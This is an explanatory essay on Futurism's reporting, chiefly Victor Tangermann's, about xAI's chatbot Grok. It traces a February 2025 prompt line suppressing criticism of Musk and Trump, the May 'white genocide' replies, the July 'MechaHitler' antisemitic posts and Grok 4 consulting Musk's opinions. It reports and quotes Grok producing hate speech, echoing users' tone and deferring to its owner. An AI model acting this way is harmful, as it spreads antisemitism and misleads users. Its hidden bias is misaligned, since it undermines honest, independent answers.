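# Victor Tangermann's reporting on Grok's false, offensive and extremist outputs

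## Who is Victor Tangermann, and what was Grok meant to be?

Victor Tangermann is a senior editor at Futurism, an online science and technology news site, and one of several writers there who have covered the failures of the chatbot Grok. Grok comes from xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in 2023. The company joined Musk's rocket firm SpaceX in February 2026 and has since changed its name, but it was called xAI throughout the events Tangermann covered. People use Grok in its own app, on the web and on X, the social network Musk bought when it was still Twitter. Since its release, Grok has produced many false, offensive and extremist statements. The best known date from July 2025, when its public account on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had wanted from the start an AI that would seek the truth and would not be "woke", his word for the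 left-wing bias he sees in rival products, and Tangermann's coverage connects Grok's behaviour to that aim.

### Tangermann and Futurism

According to his author page, Tangermann has worked at Futurism since 2017, in a role that has grown to include design, writing and, increasingly, editing. Space exploration and advanced transport are his oldest subjects. He also says he is keenly interested in "the vagaries of tech leadership" and in how generative AI, meaning software that produces text or images on request, affects society, policy and democratic institutions. Musk runs a rocket company, a car company and an AI business, so these interests were likely to lead Tangermann to write about him. He was already doing so before xAI existed. In August 2022, he reported a friend's view that Musk had surrounded himself with sycophants. This background makes Tangermann a news editor with a wide beat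 rather than a specialist in how chatbots work.

Two articles on Grok carry Tangermann's byline. He may have written others, since Futurism's listing pages show headlines without authors' names. *MAGA Angry as Elon Musk's Grok AI Keeps Explaining Why Their Beliefs…*, from the spring of 2025, describes how Donald Trump's supporters on X were annoyed when Grok would not confirm conspiracy theories or dubious claims by the president. (MAGA is short for Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again".) *Elon Boasts of Grok's Incredible Cognitive Power* covers an hour-long livestream on the evening of 9 July 2025, in which Musk presented a new model, Grok 4, as the "smartest AI in the world". Its headline contrasts the boast with posts from a few hours earlier in which Grok had called for a "Second Holocaust".

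These two articles are hard to reconcile, because Grok is too factual for the far right in the first and has produced Nazi propaganda in the second, a couple of months later. Any account of how Musk's aims affected Grok has to fit both.

Other Futurism pieces on Grok, some of them widely read, are by Tangermann's colleagues. Noor Al-Sibai's *Elon's Grok Chatbot Calculates Probability That Trump Is a Russian Asset* covered an answer that embarrassed Musk in March 2025, while he was working in Trump's White House. In May, Maggie Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Unhinged Grok AI Is Rambling About "White Genocide"* reported that Grok was bringing up South Africa, and the conspiracy theory that white people there face extermination, in replies on unrelated matters. Frank Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* followed with Grok's own statements about why. Al-Sibai's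 *"You Are Being Updated This Week"* covered Musk's anger in June at Grok for citing sources he dislikes. The site was still covering Grok in November 2026, when it published Landymore's *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*.

Futurism's articles are short and often mocking. Landymore's latest has an estimated reading time of two minutes. Punning labels often appear above the headlines, such as "Like a Broken Grok" for Dupré's article and "Grok-ocide" for Al-Sibai's on the threatened update. When SpaceX bought xAI, Futurism called xAI "Elon Musk's CSAM Company" (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), after reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of children. The text is mocking too. In his MAGA article, Tangermann calls one user's premise "preposterous" and one of Grok's replies "hilarious", and he refers to X as "X-formerly-Twitter"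 in the opening sentence.

Other people did much of the underlying reporting. Dupré credits a *New York Times* journalist, Aric Toler, with spotting the South African replies and the technology site Gizmodo with the first report. A Futurism item on disillusioned xAI staff relies on interviews by The Verge. Tangermann's MAGA article starts from a Gizmodo story, apparently *Elon Musk's Grok AI Has a Problem*, whose headline goes on to call Grok too accurate for conservatives, so Gizmodo already had the angle as well as the facts. Tangermann adds a larger selection of public posts and some history going back to 2023.

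None of this makes the article wrong. Tangermann names Gizmodo and quotes Grok's replies at some length. But somebody had found each of the seven or so replies he quotes funny or infuriating, and at least one of the exchanges had gone viral. The replies prove that Grok could produce such answers. We can't tell from them how often it did so, or how it answered the thousands of dull questions that nobody shared.

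### How Grok produces a reply

Grok runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model writes an answer by adding a likely next fragment to the text it is given, then repeating the calculation on the lengthened text until the answer is complete. The Conversation's *Grok is Elon Musk's new sassy, foul-mouthed AI* pointed out at the launch in 2023 that xAI had built Grok in much the same way as OpenAI had built ChatGPT.

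In the app, a user types a question and gets an answer in private. On X, users can also tag @grok, an automated account that replies in public. Suppose a user posts a claim about petrol prices and a reader writes underneath, "@grok is this true?" Software behind the account then puts together one long text for the model. It contains the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from xAI included with every request, the thread, which shows what "this" refers to, and the reader's question. It may also include search results, because Grok can draw on current posts from X. The model continues this text, and the account publishes the continuation under the original post.

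xAI, the questioner and anyone else who posted in the thread therefore all influence a single reply, as do, more distantly, the people who wrote the training text. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt, but this is a learned tendency, not a guarantee, and a leading question can still push the answer toward what it suggests.

Tangermann's examples illustrate this, though he does not discuss it. One user asked why Grok's answers seemed to please MAGA less "the smarter you get". The reply began, "Hey, as I get smarter, my answers aim for facts and nuance", which accepted the flattering premise and repeated its wording. But when another user asked why centrists were so much smarter than "leftards", the reply rejected the premise and described the research on intelligence and politics as mixed.

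Grok's statements about itself call for more caution. Tangermann quotes a reply in which Grok wrote that xAI had "tried to train me to appeal to the right", and elsewhere he describes Grok as "bafflingly self-aware" and "practically at war with its creator". A language model has no record of its own training. It can repeat its instructions, search results, or what people have written about it. This reply cites a 2025 *Washington Post* article, so it looks much more like a summary of press coverage than inside knowledge.

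Some of it may still be true. According to another reply in the article, xAI had "tried tweaking my responses" to stop Grok from naming Musk as a top spreader of misinformation. There is better evidence for this than Grok's word. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that users discovered in February 2025 that a change to the system prompt had briefly had this effect for both Musk and Trump. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change.

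Changing a system prompt is quite different from retraining a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training text well, and further rounds push its answers towards the manner and judgements the developer prefers. Retraining is slow and expensive, and because nobody can read the result off the numbers, developers have to question the model to see what changed. A system prompt is written in plain language, so an engineer can reword a sentence in minutes. The next reply will reflect the new wording, and deleting the sentence removes the instruction.

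xAI made such an edit in July 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded it on his blog. The company published a new line telling Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The model's internal numbers stayed as they were; only the text in front of it changed. Nor do the app and the public account have to share the same instructions. When xAI explained the South African replies, it referred specifically to "the Grok response bot's prompt on X", in a statement that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reproduced.

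Journalists often conflate Grok's prompt with its training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a generally careful piece for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counts "how the model is told to respond" as part of Grok's training. Musk's talk of "updating" Grok adds to the confusion, since the word covers both. The difference matters for working out causes. If Grok's answers on one subject change overnight and change back a few hours later, the cause is probably a prompt edit rather than retraining. A leaning that lasts for months across many subjects more probably comes from the training, although a long-standing instruction could also produce it. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) noted that Musk had suggested in June 2025 that he would retrain Grok, and that it was unclear how well this was going.

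### What Musk said he wanted

In April 2023, before he had a chatbot, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he planned to build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe. In the same interview he complained that OpenAI, which he had co-founded and later left, was training ChatGPT to be politically correct.

When Musk announced xAI that July, he stressed the positive half. Fortune's *xAI's 'rebellious' Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* (2023) gives the reasoning: a "maximally curious" and "truth-seeking" AI would take an interest in humanity and so be inclined to help it survive. This was an argument about safety, not about left or right. It is not a strong argument, since a biologist may find a species fascinating and still dissect it, but it helps explain why Musk attached so much weight to the word "truth".

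xAI unveiled Grok on 4 November 2023. The company said it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction novel, and promised wit and "a rebellious streak". A small group of testers got access first, and subscribers to X's most expensive tier followed in early December.

Many of those subscribers had expected an ally, and within days they were complaining. Tangermann wrote that Grok was "cheerfully championing everything from gender fluidity to" Joe Biden, then president. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot Grok is too woke for its audience* reported Musk's explanation that the internet is "overrun with woke nonsense" and that Grok was in beta and would get better. By 12 December, Boing Boing's *Elon Musk's AI is too woke for its target audience* (2023) was already mocking his vow to correct the "political bias". Tangermann's article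 quotes the vow most fully, with Musk promising "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

Musk and those who mocked him agreed that Grok's answers leaned left of what its buyers wanted, but they disagreed about why. Boing Boing called the "bias" basic human decency, while Gizmodo and Tangermann, writing in 2025, saw it as accuracy. Musk blamed the text that Grok had learned from, and there is some support for his view. The Decoder cites research from January 2023 which found that ChatGPT's answers also tended to be left-leaning and libertarian, so the pattern was not unique to Grok. Musk promised "immediate action" but did not specify whether xAI would rewrite the prompt or retrain the model. If he was right about the cause, it lay in the training, which is hard to change quickly.

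It also introduced neutrality between two political camps as a new target, which conflicts with following the evidence whenever one camp believes something false. Tangermann's reporting includes a good example, Trump's claim about petrol at $1.98 a gallon. Grok replied that the figure appeared to be inaccurate, as a truth-seeking system should, but to a Trump supporter that reply is the bias Musk had promised to remove.

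Musk kept using the older language. In July 2024 he described Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking & curious AI". Tech Policy Press' *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* quotes this phrase alongside his almost identical wording from a year later. Two weeks before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicised an answer in which Grok had picked Kamala Harris over Trump as the better president for the United States, citing women's rights and inclusivity among its reasons. Altman asked which of the two companies' chatbots was meant to be the "left-wing propaganda machine". Tangermann retells the episode as a sign that Musk's efforts had "done little" to stop Grok from "indulging in a grounded political reality". That description is fair for the petrol price. But no fact-check can settle who would make the better president, so Grok's choice of Harris is evidence of a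 political lean, much as Musk had complained.

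## What happened in the "MechaHitler" episode, and how did he report it?

Tangermann wrote at least four articles about the episode in about a week, including his report on the Grok 4 livestream. The other three, which bring his known pieces on Grok to five, each start from other news and treat the Nazi posts as background. A reader who saw only his articles would therefore have learned much about the embarrassment at Musk's companies but little about what had gone wrong with the chatbot.

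On Wednesday 9 July 2025, Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X. Tangermann's *CEO of Twitter Suddenly Departing After Grok's "MechaHitler" Crisis* is mostly about the advertisers X had lost under Musk, but he also writes that it is "entirely possible" that Grok's "Nazi meltdown" was a factor. This remains a guess, based only on her farewell message and the timing, and he admits that nobody knew the exact reason. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, also noted that she gave none. According to SFist's *The Grok Chatbot Is Apparently Programmed to Check for Elon Musk's Opinions* (2025), her departure might already have been planned.

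Tangermann's *Before Grok's HitlerGate Debacle, X's Head of Product Tweeted Something Absolutely Wild* is less substantial. Nikita Bier, who had joined X a week before, joked in the early hours of 8 July about leaving an office "where AI researchers are building the Antichrist", and publicly expressed regret that evening. Tangermann repeats a rumour that X had fired Bier, quoting one user of the social network Bluesky, and says that Futurism could not confirm it. The joke mentions no fault in Grok and could just as well be about AI in general, though it looks prophetic because Bier posted it before Grok's worst output.

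Only the livestream article discusses causes. Tangermann quotes Musk's explanation from that day, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He was plainly dismissive of it, taking it to suggest that a call for another Holocaust would please X's users. He then relays a more technical account from the news site The Information, whose source had worked closely with Grok models. The source thought the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version released on X seemed to lack basic controls that developers usually add after pretraining, the first stage of training. Tangermann continues that, "in other words", Grok may go on having "racist meltdowns" in the hands of its "current caretakers", and he brings up Musk's Holocaust jokes and the gestures he calls Nazi salutes. But this is a separate claim, because nothing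 he relays from the source concerns Musk's opinions.

Some of his details are also loose. According to his headline, Musk boasted "hours" after the posts, but according to his text, Grok produced them for "most of this week". The notorious ones date from Tuesday 8 July, about a day before the livestream. A picture caption describes Grok 4 as going "full Nazi", but the posts came from the previous version, as SFist correctly reported. In three of the four articles he puts "second Holocaust" in quotation marks but never quotes a post containing the words. Futurism's main report on the posts, which he may or may not have written, has the longer phrase "recommending a second Holocaust", which sounds like another journalist's description. Still, there is little doubt about the substance. In a letter to Musk on 21 July, published as Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re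 Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress also complained that Grok had endorsed violence against Jews.

### From June to 8 July

Tangermann's articles leave out the sequence of events, which began in June, when users asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 and Grok named the right. Musk complained that Grok was parroting the "legacy media" and promised to fix it. Later that month, Czopek reports, he asked people on X to send in "divisive facts" for Grok's training, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but true. An open call like this is a poor way to collect facts, because the people most eager to reply are likely to have a grievance. Nobody outside xAI knows whether xAI trained Grok on any of the replies.

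On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference, but he didn't say what had changed. xAI then rewrote Grok's published system prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the new instructions were in place by Sunday 6 July, while Fortune (2025) dates the change to Monday, citing Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI. One new line told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. A version from about two months earlier had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media.

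Fortune reported on 8 July that Grok was leaning to the right, which was much milder than Nazism. One answer referred to "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for Trump's second term. So with the new public instructions in place, Grok at first sounded like a Republican partisan.

Grok's posts became far worse the same day. When shown a screenshot of a woman, it named her as "Cindy Steinberg" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods. It said of her surname, "Every damn time", a stock phrase among antisemites. CBS News reported that when several users asked what this meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in far-left activism. In other posts it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a character in the video game Wolfenstein. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok,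 started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok later described its use of the name as "pure satire". The members of Congress wrote that it had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

xAI's staff began deleting posts that Tuesday. The company said that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", and for a time the account stopped giving written answers. Before that, Grok had mocked its developers for yanking its posts "faster than a cat on a Roomba", which Futurism presented as defiance. It was more probably the usual thing: users told Grok about the deletions in a jeering tone, and Grok jeered along. xAI also took the line about politically incorrect claims out of the published prompt. By then the trouble had spread beyond the United States, with official complaints in Turkey and Poland about what Grok had written on politicians there.

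### Musk's explanation and xAI's

On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant", putting much of the blame on the people who had prompted it. He soon gave a second explanation, that there had been a "system prompt regression". In programming, a regression is when an update breaks something that used to work, so Musk was now conceding a fault on the company's side. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* records both explanations.

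xAI's own account followed late on the night of Friday 11 July, and most reports date it to the 12th. The company apologised for "horrific behavior" and named as the root cause "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the wording. The update had been live for 16 hours, and xAI called it independent of the underlying language model. It had also introduced "deprecated code", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, which left Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts.

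Code "upstream" of the bot runs before the model does, such as the software that assembles the model's input text. Deprecated code is old code that programmers have marked for removal but not yet deleted. According to xAI, the update brought some of this code back into use, along with outdated instructions.

To find the instructions responsible, xAI ran ablations, which involve removing one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault goes away. Willison (2025) reproduced the result on his blog. The company blamed three instructions. The first was that Grok should "tell it like it is" and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The third was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the original post.

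None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a company might give any of them to a chatbot it wanted to be lively. The trouble comes from their combined effect in a bad thread. Suppose someone posts a photo of an arrested banker and remarks that the surname tells you everything. A second user replies with a knowing joke about Jews, and a third tags @grok and asks for its thoughts. The model has been told to match the thread's tone, which is sneering and conspiratorial, so a sober correction would not fit. A neutral summary would be dull and repeat what the posts already contain. That leaves adding something new in the same spirit, and the line about offending people removes one reason not to. The most likely continuation is another antisemitic joke, which the account then publishes.

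Grok's joke is now part of the thread that the model reads, so if a fourth user asks it to go further, the tone it has to match is nastier than before. xAI described this effect when it wrote that the lines had caused Grok to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech. The effect also helps explain the hundred repetitions in an hour, since many users were by then asking for more of the same.

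If xAI is right, Musk's first explanation, that users had goaded Grok and Grok was too compliant, was true but left out the important part: Grok was compliant because xAI's software had instructed it to match its users. xAI's account therefore supports both of the explanations for the rants that Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, had offered the Washington Post as alternatives: mass prodding by users, and instructions that had been "biased and flawed all along."

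The Steinberg exchange only partly fits that account. CBS reported that Grok made the remark about the surname while describing a screenshot, then elaborated when users only asked what it had meant. Grok may have been matching its own earlier post when it elaborated. But the first remark didn't reflect anyone's tone, unless somebody in the thread had already brought up the surname in that spirit.

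The word "independent" also understates the model's role. The prompt may have been all that changed that day, but how a model responds to a prompt depends on its training. Better-trained models usually refuse to match an antisemitic thread, even when their instructions ask for a human tone. The controls that The Information's source found missing would have been meant to ensure this. Max Read, a journalist who writes about the internet, had a similar doubt. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, he reports that many people questioned whether editing a prompt, the last step in shaping what a chatbot produces, could account for such a wild week. xAI could have answered them by publishing the results of its ablations, but its statement gave only the conclusion.

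xAI called the episode an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. That is hard to square with the company's record. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, counted it as the third and worst in an escalating series, after the instruction that had shielded Musk and Trump from criticism and the South African replies in May.

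### The instruction that everybody could read

Most journalists had blamed a line that is not among the three xAI blamed. Futurism's main report, following The Atlantic, traced the "Nazi tailspin" to the line about politically incorrect claims, and Czopek also put it first in her account. The line was an obvious suspect because it had appeared just before the trouble started and xAI had deleted it just after. Anyone could read it, since xAI posts Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

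Reporters also could not have found the "tell it like it is" line by reading the published prompts more carefully. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the prompts' history and found that the line had never been there. He pointed out that xAI updates the public copy by hand, called this "clearly not adequate for the job", and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

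Automatic publication might not have helped here, although it would fix an out-of-date copy. If old code was inserting instructions while the software assembled the prompt, the model received instructions that were in no current prompt file. The gap in the history also has a fairly innocent explanation. xAI began publishing its prompts only in May 2025, so any line it had retired before then would never have appeared. In either case, if xAI's account is correct, the published prompts that the press examined did not contain the cause.

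The public line may still have contributed to the posts. It means much the same as the instruction to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and the two may have strengthened each other. But the timing supports xAI's account. The public line was in place by 6 or 7 July, and Fortune noticed a tilt to the right. The Nazi posts came on 8 July, when xAI says the faulty update was live. The public line also required claims to be well substantiated, which should have ruled out most of what Grok wrote that day, though a language model may not apply such a condition reliably.

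xAI itself seems not to have thought the line very dangerous. By 11 July, Willison had found an instruction about politically incorrect claims in the prompt of the new model, Grok 4. He was surprised, since the company had removed it from Grok 3's prompt only days before, apparently because of the "MechaHitler" posts.

Grok 4 soon called itself "MechaHitler" too, but for a different reason. Grok 3 had been told to match the users it was replying to. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the meme about its predecessor. A reader who saw only screenshots could not have told these two faults apart. Willison records that on 15 July xAI changed the prompt so that Grok would not trust outside sources on questions about its own identity.

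### What Tangermann did with the explanations

Tangermann's three articles of 9 and 10 July came out before xAI explained what had happened, so he can't be blamed for leaving out its account. He mocked Musk's explanation, reported The Information's without building on it, and did not mention the line about politically incorrect claims, which was the leading suspected cause at the time and had been quoted in Futurism's main report. By leaving that line out, he happened to avoid the mistake of blaming it, which more diligent reporters made.

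None of the four articles carries a later correction or addition, which is fairly normal for quick news items. An omission in Tangermann's *The Pentagon Is Pumping $200 Million Into Elon Musk's AI*, published a few days after the apology, is harder to excuse. He again describes a "full-blown Nazi meltdown" but mentions neither the 16-hour update nor the revived instructions. By then xAI's statement had been widely reported, and the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) had quoted one of the instructions responsible in a headline dated 11 July. Tangermann does report another discovery from those days, that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering, and he uses it to argue that Musk had pushed Grok to echo his "right-wing extremist beliefs".

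Tangermann could have reported xAI's explanation without believing it. Readers could then have weighed the company's claim of a technical accident against his view that Musk's politics were the cause. Both explanations could be true, because someone at xAI had once written the sentence about offending politically correct people, and presumably meant it.

### Contracts lost and won

The Pentagon article is also misleading about the award. On 14 July, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in a single notice (CDAO, 2025). Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million and was for developing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for military use. Tangermann leaves out the other three companies and quotes the office's head, Doug Matty, as if he had been praising a partnership with xAI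 in particular. The $200 million was also a maximum, so the Pentagon had not committed itself to "pumping" the whole sum into Grok.

There was more evidence for his complaint than he knew. Office of Senator Warren's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025) describes a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren sent to the department in September. She cited reports that xAI was a "late-in-the-game addition" that nobody had considered for such contracts before March 2025. She asked how its contract differed from the others and who would be accountable for any failures, and listed Grok's antisemitic posts among her main concerns. An article comparing the four awardees could have raised the same question in July.

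xAI apparently did lose another deal over the episode, with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the federal government. Wired broke the story in August, based on emails that The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract* describes. The emails showed a planned partnership falling apart after Grok praised Hitler. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, found some support for this when it reported that the reseller Carahsoft had stopped listing xAI's products among its federal offerings. At Futurism, Tangermann's colleague Landymore covered the story in *Grok's "MechaHitler" Meltdown Reportedly Cost xAI a Massive Government Contract*, with the caveat "if confirmed".

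"Massive" is probably the wrong word if it refers to money. FedScoop reported that the deal was to resemble the GSA's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT. xAI lost access to federal offices, but only until 25 September 2025, when the GSA announced an agreement with the company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) gives the price as 42 cents per organisation, for a term running to March 2027.

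## Which other Grok failures came from its instructions?

The July posts were the third scandal in five months that xAI blamed on Grok's prompt. Tangermann seems to have left the first two to others. Neither is the subject of any of his five known pieces, and colleagues wrote the signed Futurism reports on them. He did comment on a separate fault, Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, and treated it as Musk's doing. That fault came to light in the same week as the Nazi posts. The two earlier scandals are a useful comparison because an instruction was in fact to blame for them.

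### February 2025: sources to ignore

About a week after Grok 3's release, a user asked it who was the "biggest disinformation spreader" on X and demanded to see its instructions. According to Al-Sibai's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, the instructions included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat, a technology news site, credited the screenshots of the exchange to a user who writes about AI and law as Wyatt Walls. In a post that the Latin Times reproduced, Walls said the line was in the part of the prompt about search results.

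Because of that placement, the line affected answers through the model's search results. The model was supposed to disregard one kind of page, and an answer built from the remaining pages would tend to leave Musk out, even though the line did not forbid criticism of him.

A chatbot can invent instructions when asked for them, so the screenshots alone would not have proved much. But Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the line. He told users that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025) and insisted that Musk had played no part in it.

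xAI removed the line once users had pointed it out. Futurism then put much the same question to Grok, which answered that people frequently identified Musk as one of the most significant spreaders of disinformation on X. So outsiders had read the instruction, the company had admitted to it, and the behaviour had gone when the instruction went. It is hard to ask for better evidence of a cause. The story about the employee is weaker, since it rests on Babuschkin's word.

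Al-Sibai also writes that, in the same days, Grok 3 said both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, which Babuschkin called a "really terrible and bad failure". She reports no instruction that could have caused this. xAI responded by adding an instruction that if a user asks who deserves to die, Grok should reply that an AI is not allowed to make that choice. A strange sentence in Grok's prompt may therefore have caused a failure or been added to fix one, and a reader who sees only the current version can't always tell which.

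### May 2025: South Africa in every thread

Somebody changed the @grok account's prompt on Wednesday 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time according to the xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. For several hours that day, users who tagged the account on almost any subject got a paragraph about South Africa. 404 Media reported that a baseball podcast got one when it asked for a Baltimore Orioles player's statistics. Somebody who had written only "@grok analysis" under a video of a piglet also got one.

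Dupré called the reason unclear, as xAI had not yet explained anything, but one of the exchanges she collected contains a strong clue. A user had asked for background to a video of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, talking about a budget bill. Grok replied that it could not check the claim, because "the context mentions 'Kill the Boer' and white genocide" and did not name a bill. ("Kill the Boer" is an anti-apartheid song.) Neither the video nor the user had mentioned South Africa. "Context" usually means the text a model is given, so the likeliest explanation is that the subject had already been added to that text on xAI's side.

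Jen Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, reached a similar conclusion because the replies were so alike. In an Associated Press story carried by the TV station WAVY, she said it didn't matter what users asked. She thought someone had "hard-coded" the response, or variations on it, and had made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended.

If the aim was propaganda, Grok's replies were odd. Under the piglet video, it called the evidence for genocide "inconclusive". When the user protested that the video was about a pig, it apologised and added that the claims "lack evidence". Yet Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025) quotes another post in which Grok wrote, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". If that was roughly what the prompt said, Grok followed only part of it. It raised the subject even where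 it was irrelevant but mostly did not take the required view, perhaps because its training text and search results contained so much against that view.

This partial effect is consistent with how language models work. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR after the July posts that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. A paragraph about South Africa in the prompt makes words about South Africa more likely in any reply, even under a post about a piglet, where a human employee with the same instructions would know not to mention the subject.

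xAI gave its explanation on Thursday night. An "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against the company's policies and values. The company did not publish the added text or name the person responsible. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. The prompt is thus the confirmed cause, but its wording is known only from what Grok wrote about it. NPR also lists Holocaust denial among Grok's failures that month, and an instruction about a single political topic would not obviously account for that. Futurism's July report on the Nazi posts went further than xAI and took Musk's own posts about South Africa as a strong sign that he had been involved.

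xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and run a 24-hour monitoring team. Futurism pointed out that no regulator could enforce these promises. The promise of review is a little embarrassing because xAI had already blamed an unapproved change in February.

Publishing the prompts did make a difference. Babuschkin had described them as open in February, but users had to get the model to recite them. A file on GitHub has a dated history, so anyone can see when a sentence was added or removed without relying on the chatbot. But they still depend on xAI to keep the file complete, and in July it was incomplete. The monitoring also worked poorly that month, since the faulty update ran for 16 hours.

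### July 2025: Grok 4 looks up its owner

On 10 July, the day after Musk's livestream, the data scientist Jeremy Howard posted that Grok 4 "focuses nearly entirely on finding out what Elon thinks". In the post, which TechSpot reproduces, he said he had used a new chat with no custom instructions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that he asked about Israel and Palestine, and that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views. This count comes from a single answer, so it doesn't establish how often Grok's research was this lopsided.

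Others soon found the same thing. In *Grok*, a post on his blog, Willison (2025) describes paying for an account, asking Grok 4 "Who do you support" in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and demanding a one-word answer. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, so it writes working notes before it answers, and the app displayed them. They began with the remark that Grok has no personal opinions but is "built to seek truth". Grok then searched X for Musk's posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes notes that another user obtained, in which Grok had written that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

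Grok did not always search for Musk's views. TechCrunch found that it did so for questions on abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). In AFP's own test for *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Grok looked up Musk's views on whether humans should colonise Mars and gave his opinion as its main response. The results also varied from run to run. When one user asked the Israel question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

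Willison checked whether a hidden line was telling Grok to defer to Musk, as in February, and found none. Grok recited its system prompt when he asked, and the relevant passage told it to search for sources representing all parties. He also asked for the instructions to its search tool, roughly where the February line had been, and they didn't mention Musk either. This isn't conclusive, because a recited prompt may be incomplete, and a day later xAI admitted that lines missing from its published prompts had caused the Nazi posts.

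Willison got better evidence by changing the wording of his question. When he asked who "one" should support, instead of who "you" support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. An instruction to check Musk's views on contested subjects should have applied to both versions, so the difference suggests that the word "you" was the trigger.

Willison guessed that the model looked for Musk's opinion without any instruction about him. The prompt identified it as Grok 4, built by xAI, and it had learned in training that Musk owns xAI. When a user asked for its opinion, it had none, so it looked for its owner's instead, and the posts it found shaped the answer.

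xAI's explanation of 15 July was nearly the same. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". Two days earlier, xAI had added a note to the prompt saying that this was not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". So the new line about independent analysis was a stopgap for a fault that lay deeper, much like the line about the death penalty.

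The surname fault, which led Grok 4 to the "MechaHitler" meme, had a similar origin. xAI first instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity, but this seems to have been too weak. According to Willison's *14 posts tagged "grok"*, the company later added "even when asked", presumably because users had found they could get round the instruction just by asking.

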